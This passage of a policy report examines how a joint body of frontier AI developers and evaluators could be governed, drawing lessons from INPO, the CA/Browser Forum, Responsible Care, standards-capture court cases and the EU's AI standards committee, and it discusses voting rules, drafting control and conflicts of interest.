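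In December 1984, INPO inspectors found that performance at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant was declining, and they told the company's top executives. A year later they found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5, the worst grade. According to the National Commission, a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running. INPO's president, Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive, sent a team back to check progress and met the executives privately. In November 1986 INPO raised the grade to 4.

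Less than five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) cites inattentive operators in the control room and managers who had failed to identify and correct the problem. The decisive reports came from six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had told management about the operators' conduct, without result, and then gone to the NRC. In later interviews, staff described video games, paper-ball fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

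INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company's approach to running nuclear plants was "unlikely to change noticeably in the foreseeable future". In September the NRC's chairman rebuked the executives, and his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard the chairman give, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 that autumn. At the end of one visit the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

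In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that only people at the plant had lost their jobs. He asked the company to send copies to the NRC, to NEIL and to the plant's co-owners. According to the campaign group TMIA (2019), Austin resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding the letter. The company produced a full recovery plan in April, after what the NRC called "considerable prodding" from the NRC itself and other outside organisations.

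Private pressure from peers had therefore failed for more than two years with executives who did not want to listen, and it worked after the regulator had closed the plant. The insurer's influence had not been enough either, although NEIL had required copies of INPO's evaluations as a condition of the company's insurance since 1984. INPO could threaten to involve the NRC, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (cited in King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

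The industry's record improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the National Commission reports that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every US plant belonged to it and the NRC was working on the same problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting too leniently.

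### The CA/Browser Forum

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital file confirming that the site controls the bank's web address. Companies called certificate issuers check applicants and sign the certificates. If an issuer gives a thief a certificate for the bank's address, the thief can impersonate the bank to any browser that trusts that issuer. The CA/Browser Forum writes the minimum rules for issuers, and outside auditors check that issuers follow them. Each browser maker then decides which issuers its software will trust. In this report's terms, the issuers are the audited firms and the browser makers are relying parties.

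Issuers and browser makers vote as separate classes under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and half plus one of the votes cast by browser makers, not counting abstentions. A company that qualifies for both classes must choose one. Members vote on a public mailing list, so anyone can see who opposed a stricter rule. The auditors' professional bodies, such as the accountants' WebTrust task force, may attend meetings and join discussions but have no vote. This keeps auditors from voting for rules that would bring them more work, but it also means that auditors, who know how issuers get round the rules, must persuade someone else to propose a change.

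Votes on how long a certificate may last show how the rule works. Shorter lifetimes improve security because a certificate can become wrong, for instance when a web address changes hands, but they also make more work for issuers' customers. In 2019 issuers rejected a shorter limit by 20 votes to 11, with 2 abstentions (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). Early in 2020 Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. That July the forum adopted a package named "Browser Alignment", which issuers backed by 15 votes to 4 and browser makers by 5 to 0, with 1 abstention in each group (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC031*, 2020).

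In April 2025 the forum went much further and agreed to cut the limit from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 issuers in favour, none against and 5 abstaining. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. The change would have failed if nine of those 25 issuers had voted no. The long timetable probably helped to win the issuers over, as did the memory of 2020, when their veto delayed the browser makers by less than a year.

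The forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Browser makers punish issuers, each acting alone. In 2016 Mozilla found that the Chinese issuer WoSign had backdated certificates to evade a ban on an obsolete security method and had concealed its purchase of another issuer. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both companies and refused further audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would phase out trust in certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, after Symantec failed to properly supervise partners that issued certificates for it. Symantec sold its certificate business that year. Google acted against Entrust in 2024 after a series of compliance failures.

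This threat is credible because website owners will not pay for certificates that make Chrome display a warning. An issuer can lose most of its business without any committee voting to expel it. Entrust kept its vote in the forum and was one of the five that abstained in 2025.

The arrangement gives a few browser makers a lot of power over an industry in which some of them compete. Google, for example, runs its own issuer. Website owners, who must replace their certificates more often, have no vote. The number of browser makers voting can also be very small. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC095v3* (2026) records a February 2026 vote in which only Apple and Mozilla took part for the browser makers, so either could have blocked the proposal. The arrangement has still worked fairly well for security, because the browser makers want their users to be safe and do not depend on issuers for income.

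The forum also has a simple way to reduce antitrust risk, which worries AI developers. At the start of each face-to-face meeting, someone reads out a statement forbidding members to discuss prices, costs, customers, planned services or the division of markets. A body for AI could copy this, although the statement would not cover an agreement to delay models.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care the next year. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent.

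Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to work on reducing its waste, for example, but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but a decade later it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

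King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual emissions and that estimate, in standardised units, and each firm by the average score of its plants, weighted by size.

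The firms that joined were already dirtier than others in their branch, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 units a year for firms, roughly a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement, and 0.021 for plants. Both differences were statistically significant, but not when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm or plant only with itself over time. But few firms joined or left during the period, so this method had little data on the effect of membership.

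King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after 1990. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. This gap remained significant with fixed effects. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully or already made the easy cuts, which would explain some of the gap. The models also explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others, and the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that the programme slowed its members down, but good evidence that it did not make them cut emissions faster than non-members.

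The programme may have done more for reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory institution. The members wanted this protection, but it could also weaken their reason to police one another, since careful firms would lose less by tolerating careless ones. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by working on public perception instead of pollution.

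The obvious remedy was to have outsiders check members' compliance. In reply to the study, a representative of the programme told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification.

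Two studies found that third-party certification made no measurable difference to plants' emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. These results don't rule out a small benefit. A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, and a plant can have an excellent system on paper while emitting as much as before.

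Members' plants did receive fewer planned government inspections than non-members' plants, and possibly more lenient ones, according to Li and Khanna (2018), *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* Inspectors seem to have treated membership as a sign of good behaviour, though the studies of emissions and accidents give them little reason to. The programme now has nearly 1,200 plants under third-party audit, and its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). Without a comparison with non-members, it is unclear whether the programme caused the cut.

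### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

| Condition | Nuclear power | Web certificates | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure hurts all | Yes | Partly | Yes, through reputation | For a catastrophe, but less for ordinary failures |
| Someone can punish | Regulator, and to some extent the insurer | Browser makers | Rarely used power to expel | No one reliably |
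| Others can observe results | Regulator and peers can | Yes | Yes, for emissions | Only in part |
| Few members | 26 utilities | About 30 issuers and 4 browser makers voting in 2025 | 130 to 160 firms in the 1990s | A handful of developers |

**Shared damage.** A sufficiently bad AI accident would probably lead to restrictions on every developer, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But US utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories and could not take one another's customers, whereas AI users who lose trust in one developer's model can switch to a rival's the same day. Restrictions can also affect a single developer, as when the export-control order in June froze only Anthropic's models. A developer may therefore lose from a rival's catastrophe but gain from its smaller failures, which are the ones a safety body would want members to report and learn from.

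**A mixed body needs a relying party able to punish.** Frontier AI most clearly fails this condition. The large cloud providers are in the best position to copy the browser makers, since they could refuse to host a model that failed an audit. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models or own shares in companies that do. Insurers could raise premiums, as NEIL does, if they knew how to price the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and that they require audits of the AI systems they buy. Government purchasing looks like the quickest route, since only one large customer has to decide to require audits.

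**Observable results.** A regulator can count emergency shutdowns and anyone can examine a published certificate, but AI has no equally good measure of safety. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, describes the field as "still the Wild West". Evaluators usually work out with each client what counts as safe, so their results are hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Incident reports would help only if developers report their own incidents honestly and use a common definition. Even good data would not be enough, because chemical emissions were public throughout the 1990s and Responsible Care still did not make its members improve any faster.

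Frontier AI meets the condition of having few members, for now. Three companies are planning SAFA, and six signed the White House accord. A few large firms can meet, agree and watch one another more easily than 160 can, but they can also collude more easily. Failures by developers outside the group would also damage its members.

On this evidence, a mixed body for frontier AI would at first resemble Responsible Care more than INPO. It could still help develop test methods and exchange information about incidents, where a half-hearted member does limited harm. Letting it certify companies or models as safe while nobody can punish a bad result would be a mistake, because governments and buyers may relax their own checks in response, as inspectors apparently did with chemical plants.

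The National Commission reached a similar view of offshore drilling. It thought an industry safety institute could help, but only as a supplement to a strong regulator. It also expected the INPO model to fit the oil industry less well, because oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities, guard more secrets from competitors and fear antitrust claims. All of this applies to AI developers. As a warning, the commission cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the SEC left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

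### The alternatives

An **evaluators-only body** gives developers no vote, so it can set minimum terms for access and publication without asking the companies that would have to grant them, as the AI Evaluator Forum has done. However, it cannot make developers accept those terms, and an evaluator short of work may accept weaker ones. Fathom reports that many evaluators also have business relationships with companies they might evaluate. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being purely independent was "nearly impossible" at present. This kind of body is best suited to writing a code of conduct and agreeing on a common bargaining position.

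Unlike the other options, a **government tester** could have a legal right to examine a model and the power to keep it off the market. It could also work with classified information. CAISI has neither of those legal powers and tests by agreement with developers. A new law could grant them, but expertise would still be a problem. The National Commission thought it unrealistic to expect regulators to know as much as the oil industry, partly because government salaries are lower, and the gap in AI is probably larger. Ministers can also change a government tester's priorities or replace its director for political reasons. If the tester makes a mistake, developers have no other tester whose result would count.

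Under a system of **licensed private verifiers**, a public authority decides what a verifier must establish and licenses private organisations to carry out the examinations. It can withdraw a licence for bad work. Brundage and colleagues propose a version in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke private auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. This would allow better pay and faster changes than a government tester could manage, with more authority than an industry group.

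The body would also need a way to keep its standards current. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards soon become obsolete. ChatGPT, for instance, gained new underlying models, image input and image generation in less than a year. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods and examines how a company develops its systems as well as the finished product. They want developers, auditors, governments and people harmed by AI to take part. Such a board would be a mixed body with a wider membership than those in the current industry plans.

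The main danger with licensing is that, as with Responsible Care's certificates, competent outsiders will confirm that companies have the right procedures while safety stays the same. To avoid this, a verifier has to test whether the safeguards work, and a developer that fails has to lose something it cares about, such as a government contract or permission to release the model.

Licensed verifiers under a public supervisor are the best of these options if a legislature is willing to create them. Developers and evaluators could then draft the test methods together for the supervisor to approve, much as INPO worked alongside the NRC. Where such a law is unlikely, it is more practical for evaluators to agree terms among themselves, for a government tester to examine the most dangerous capabilities, and for large buyers to refuse models that have not passed both sets of tests.

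## Allocating seats and votes and writing the standard

The founders of a mixed-membership body, in which developers and evaluators write test methods together, must decide which categories of member to have, what share of the votes each category may hold, and what majority a proposal needs. A bad decision on one can undermine good decisions on the others.

### Categories and shares

The best-known rule for dividing seats comes from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits the writers of US national standards. Under its *Essential Requirements*, a committee should sort its members by interest and consider at least producers, users and people with a general interest. Usually, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or more than half on any other committee. A committee that exceeds these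 limits has to look for members from the groups it lacks.

These categories don't suit AI very well, because evaluators are neither producers nor ordinary users of models. They would probably be classed as general interest, alongside universities and consumer groups. But evaluators get more business when a standard requires more testing, so they need their own category.

A body might have 30 voting members: 8 developers, 10 consultancies and deployers (companies that build other firms' models into their own products or operations), 7 evaluators and 5 public members from universities, unions and patient groups. It would pass ANSI's test, since the largest category has exactly a third of the seats. But a consultancy that installs a developer's models for clients has a strong reason to vote with that developer, and so does a deployer whose product would stop working without those models. The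 developers and these 10 firms together hold 18 votes, or 60 per cent.

Founders could reduce this problem by classifying members by their source of income. A firm that earns more than, say, a tenth of its revenue from work on one developer's models would vote in the developers' category, as would a firm in which a developer owns shares. If all 10 firms in the example met that description, the enlarged category would have 18 members. The other members have 12 votes, so the 18 would have to share 6 votes to stay within a third of the total, and some would rather leave. The threshold is also arbitrary, and firms just above it will rearrange their contracts to get below it. Even so, a rough income rule is better than letting each company choose its own category. The rule should also give a corporate group one vote, however many subsidiaries it has.

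### The majority

The 30-member body passes rules by simple majority, which takes 16 votes. The 8 developers can pass a rule with the support of 8 of the 10 firms that depend on them, even if all 12 evaluators and public members vote against it.

Under a class vote, a proposal has to pass separately in each category. If the threshold is two thirds, any three evaluators or any two public members can block a proposal that weakens a test, but any three developers can block one that makes it stricter. The table compares four possible rules, assuming that all 30 members vote.

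| Majority needed | Passing a weaker standard takes | Blocking a weaker one takes | Blocking a stricter one takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of all votes (16) | 8 developers and 8 allies | 7 evaluators and 8 allies | 8 developers and 7 allies |
| Two thirds of all votes (20) | 8 developers and 12 allies | 7 evaluators and 4 allies | 8 developers and 3 allies |
| More than half of every category | 5 developers, 6 consultancies or deployers, 4 evaluators, 3 public members | 4 evaluators | 4 developers |
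| Two thirds of every category | 6 developers, 7 consultancies or deployers, 5 evaluators, 4 public members | 3 evaluators | 3 developers |

The evaluators' veto is less useful than the developers' because when nothing passes, the existing standard stays in force while the models keep changing. A test written for chatbots misses much of what can go wrong when a model works alone for days, so evaluators who block changes to that test are preserving a standard that becomes less useful every month. Before the first standard exists, evaluators have nothing to preserve, and three developers can block its adoption. Founders should therefore agree on a first standard before they grant vetoes.

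Turnout also matters, especially in small categories. If only three of the five public members vote, two of them can decide the category's vote. Only two browser makers voted on one CA/Browser Forum ballot. A body can require a minimum turnout in each category, but then it should pay its public members for their time. Otherwise, the members with the least money could be too busy to attend, which would hold up everyone's work.

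### Breaking a deadlock

The simplest remedy is to make it easier to tighten a standard than to loosen it. Suppose tightening needs 16 votes out of 30, while loosening still needs two thirds of every category. The evaluators and public members could then tighten a test with the support of four consultancies or deployers, and developers alone could not stop them.

Evaluators earn money from testing, so they might keep adding tests that catch nothing and use their veto to protect those tests. The body could prevent this by having each new test lapse after a year unless a full class vote confirms it. This would give developers a veto after all, but only once everyone can see what the test has cost and what it has found.

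An expiry date on the whole standard is riskier, because it puts pressure on developers only if they expect something stricter to replace it. If the standard lapses with no replacement, three developers can abolish it by refusing to renew it.

The body could also refer a deadlock to someone outside. A public supervisor, where one exists, can set the rule itself if members fail to agree within, say, 90 days. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such supervisor under current plans, but its charter could name an independent arbitrator. Each side would submit a final text, and the arbitrator would have to choose one unchanged, which gives both sides a reason to submit something moderate. The arbitrator should serve a single fixed term, because an arbitrator who depended on the developers for reappointment would not be independent.

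### Two ways round the voting rules

In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was close to approving plastic conduit, a pipe that protects electrical wires in buildings. Most states and many cities wrote the association's electrical code into law, so approval would have opened a large market. An expert panel had backed the change, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

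Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest maker, brought 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, seated the recruits in groups and directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If every recruit voted, the proposal would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

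The association's board decided that the steel companies had got round the rules without breaking them, and let the result stand. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust liability. But that ruling came eight years after the vote. A body can prevent this sort of packing more easily by giving each organisation one vote and closing the list of voters several months before a ballot.

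Even with a class vote, the steel companies could have blocked plastic conduit from within the producers' category. Class votes treat each category as having one interest, when its members may be rivals. If most developers in an AI body keep their models' weights private, they could use their category's veto to block a workable test for open-weight models. When a decision could favour some developers over others, it would be safer to leave it to members who compete with none of them.

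A company can also distort a standard without winning a vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that nearly every US state had adopted by the 1970s. McDonnell & Miller was the leading maker of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 it lost an important customer to a small rival, Hydrolevel, whose version had a time delay.

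A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared the answer to a question he had helped write. The reply implied that a time delay made the device unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

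In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Members of an AI evaluation body would face the same temptation as those volunteers. If the body's standard requires "reasonable efforts" to get past a model's safeguards, somebody will have to decide whether a week of automated attacks is reasonable, and the answer may determine whether a competitor's model passes. The body should publish each such question with the name of whoever asked it, let only members without a stake draft the answer, and show the draft to all members before it is issued.

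### The European committee on AI

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some used in workplaces and courts, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company that follows it complies with the requirements it covers. In 2021, the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards.

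CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and its secretariat did not answer a request for one. For its report *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part, then added others named in posts and conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

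The sample is incomplete and may be skewed. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every person's membership, and the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts at the time. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* later gave a figure of more than 1,000. Consultants and company staff probably advertise this work more than civil servants do, because they use LinkedIn to find clients and jobs, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to report their membership online.

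A questionnaire produced the opposite result. In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), asked which interests experts represented. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. It gave no response rate, and the results are on a password-protected platform. "Independents" might include self-employed consultants with technology companies as clients. In January 2025 the Commission had told the campaign group that industry was still in the majority. The true share will stay unknown until the committee publishes its members' employers and clients.

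In their reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC did not dispute the campaign group's count or offer another. They cited their rule against sharing working documents with outsiders, and pointed to a website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and the public enquiry on finished drafts. One of their confidentiality rules is narrower than critics have suggested. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when using information that is missing from the official minutes, unless they have consent. *Bias baked in* quotes the prohibition without these limits.

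National standards bodies vote on the drafts, each after consulting its own committee, so a headcount of participants doesn't show who has the votes. The four organisations that the EU funds to speak for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), corporate interests hold 56 per cent of the places on the French committee, 50 per cent on the British and 58 per cent on the Dutch.

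A multinational can join several of these committees at once. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made the same point in a meeting and turned out to have "the same line manager". Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, heard similar accounts of international committees when they interviewed 50 standards experts, which makes the story more credible. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21, though a head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position. Voting by country is a type of class vote, which gives no protection if the same company sits in most of the classes.

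The time people can give to standards work is just as unequal. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Newcomers can take more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures.

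JTC 21 had 40 standards published or in progress in November 2025, 31 of them intended to support EU law. By February 2026 the Commission had not yet listed any of the AI Act standards in the Official Journal, and it said it was concerned about the delay. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are delayed. The Commission said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps but had no plans to write common specifications, so this power puts little pressure on JTC 21 to work faster.

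The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed an inquiry into this on 25 November. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more open procedures. The Commission had argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the public has no overriding claim to see them. A new body can avoid years of argument over this by committing in its charter, before anyone has a draft they want to keep private, to publish its members, votes and minutes.

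### Who holds the pen

Whoever writes the first draft has more influence than one vote provides, because the other members spend their time reacting to it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that work often begins with a blank page and an open call for contributions. A company can submit its existing internal policy, and if the committee builds on it, the company has little left to do to comply.

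JTC 21's dispute over quality management shows how much influence a draft can have. The international committee on AI standards, SC 42, had already written ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. The same Microsoft employee edited that standard and JTC 21's item on quality management. Large American companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt the international text, according to an expert who sat on both committees. That text defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own profits.

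The Commission eventually ruled the text unsuitable. JTC 21's members agreed to go through it line by line and keep what fitted. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. None of this shows that the editor behaved improperly, since the definition of risk was the one international standards normally use. The expert said nobody on SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

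Non-voting organisations or independent chairs can also lead the drafting. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations without a vote, convenes the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. For the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, the Commission appointed independent chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. The campaign group objected that developers had their own workshops with the chairs, without other interested parties present.

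The best choice for a mixed body is probably an editor on its own payroll. Members would propose wording, and the editor would publish who proposed each clause. This would cost little, and readers could see at once if, for example, a developer had written the definition of a serious incident.

Public comment helps if it comes early enough. CEN and CENELEC open their enquiry once a draft is complete, when changing its structure would mean starting again. It would be better to invite comments on the outline and again on the full text, and to publish an answer to every substantial objection. But comment can't replace seats, because large companies have staff to write detailed submissions, and some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that anything short of full participation would leave them without real influence.

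The body also needs a rule on when members must step aside. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest and every AI developer would have to leave. That is a fair objection to a blanket ban, but a narrower rule is possible. Developers' staff could help draft requirements that apply to everyone, but step aside when the body interprets a requirement for their own model or a competitor's. Evaluators would also step aside when the body chooses between their test method and a rival's.

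Members who lose a vote should be able to publish their reasons together with the standard. A hospital choosing a model would benefit from knowing that three evaluators thought the required number of tries was too low to detect rare failures. Publication may encourage some members to try to impress the public, and compromise is easier in private. But an evaluator that loses a vote and can't publicly explain its objection is lending its name to a standard it thinks is weak. The NIST consortium's restrictions on public statements come close to putting evaluators in that position.

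### Separating the standard from the tools and the tests

Another option, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, is to have separate institutions handle specifications, testing tools and evaluations. No industry money would pay for the specifications, but AI companies would pay for the shared tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an institution that has RAND's national security expertise with one that knows civil rights, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

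Under the proposal, a company would have to capture several institutions to control the result. In the 30-member body, by contrast, a developer unhappy with a test could seek votes from the same members to rewrite the standard and, if the body also commissioned tests, to choose a more lenient evaluator. The proposal's shared tools would also make evaluators' results easier to compare.

But specifications and tools are hard to separate. A program that runs a safety test has settings for how many times to repeat a question, how long to let an agent work and which answers count as refusals. If companies control the program, they can alter the results without changing the specification. The institution that writes the specifications would therefore have to approve these settings, and anyone should be able to inspect the code.

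The funding rule is also hard to apply. Under it, "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence how standards are set. But developers pay the salaries of the experts they send to meetings, so a strict reading would exclude those experts and their knowledge of how the models work. A workable version would let them give evidence and comment on drafts, but not vote on the standard or write it.

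Neutral funding is also scarce. The EU gives average operating grants of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation that takes part in standard-setting and €366,000 a year to ETUC. These grants cover all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. Charitable money may come from people who have invested in AI companies, as Bak-Coleman found among evaluators' funders. Governments are the obvious alternative, but they may want to influence the standards they pay for.

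Founders who can't find enough neutral funding should still separate writing the standard from running the evaluations. This separation requires two sets of staff and two boards with no members in common, and it removes the most direct way for a developer to punish an unwelcome finding. The two groups still need some contact, because people who never run tests tend to write untestable requirements. Evaluators could publicly report faults in the standard and let the institution that writes it decide what to change.

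### Zero drafts and fast revision

NIST's zero drafts are another way to keep any one company from writing the first draft. In this project, announced in March 2025, the agency collects views from anyone and writes the text itself. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for the standard on testing invited comments in any form, including emailed lists and group discussions, and NIST made the submissions public. The finished draft goes to the American committee that takes part in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts it as a project, the usual negotiations begin, and NIST has no more influence than any other contributor.

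This makes it much easier to take part early, and a measurement agency is a good choice to write the draft. However, the later negotiations take place in the same system where large companies have the most staff and experience. The draft is also a general framework, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast for detailed technical requirements. This leaves open most of the choices that determine whether a particular model passes.

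Companies have already tried to influence those choices. In its comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models and recommended its own technical reports as a basis. Separate guidance makes sense because the risks of such a model are much harder to list in advance than those of a program that reads X-rays. The forum also wanted the standard to explain "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. A single comparison is sensible, but if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and the baseline moves up each time, every model can pass while the total danger keeps growing. A standard that uses marginal risk should therefore fix the baseline at a set date.

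Speed is a problem for any of these arrangements. ISO, the international standards organisation, takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Shortcuts exist, but they warn that these allow less scrutiny and could make capture easier. Some interviewees found that wider participation slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions that were nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional organisations should standardise well-understood practices and leave detailed, fast-changing specifications to more agile bodies, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes. They studied bias in language models, but the difference in speed applies equally to tests for dangerous capabilities. The drawback is that the agile bodies tend to work more closely with developers.

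A mixed body can get some of both by writing its standard in two layers. The main text, which only a class vote could change, would state what a test has to achieve. A technical annex, which a small group of specialists could revise within weeks, would state how to run the test. In the earlier example of a failure that occurs on average once in 100 independent tries, the main text might require a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. The annex would specify 299 tries, the smallest whole number *n* for which 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95 when the failure rate *p* is 0.01.

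If members later decide that a failure once in 1,000 tries is also unacceptable, the number of tries required rises to 2,995. That decision is about how much risk the public should bear and how much testing developers should pay for, so it belongs in the main text. But if evaluators invent a method that finds the same failures in fewer tries, the specialists can adopt it without reopening the argument about risk.

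The specialists' powers need limits because a change in method can hide a change in the pass mark. Their group should include both evaluators and developers' engineers, and it should publish evidence that a new method detects at least as many failures as the old one. If, say, five members from at least two categories object, the change should go to a full vote. To keep test questions secret, the body can publish only a description of what they cover for comment and let a few specialists without ties to any developer check the questions themselves.

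## Finding and managing members' conflicts of interest

A member can step aside from a decision only if it admits to a stake or somebody else knows about it. A mixed-membership body therefore needs a register of the ties between its auditors and the firms they audit, and a rule for each kind of tie. There are four basic remedies. *Disclosure* means publishing the tie and continuing to take part. *Recusal* keeps a person or organisation out of a particular decision or audit. A *cooling-off period* keeps them out for a fixed time after the tie ends. A *ban* forbids anyone who wants to audit a firm from having that tie to it.

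### What goes into the register

| Tie | Harm it can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The auditor softens a report to win the next contract | Disclosure; a ban above a set share of the auditor's income |
| Equity | The auditor gains when the developer's value rises | Ban |
| Free model access or computing credit | The developer can withdraw it after a bad report | Disclosure, with the same written terms for every auditor |
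| Consulting on controls | The auditor later judges its own work | Ban on auditing those controls |
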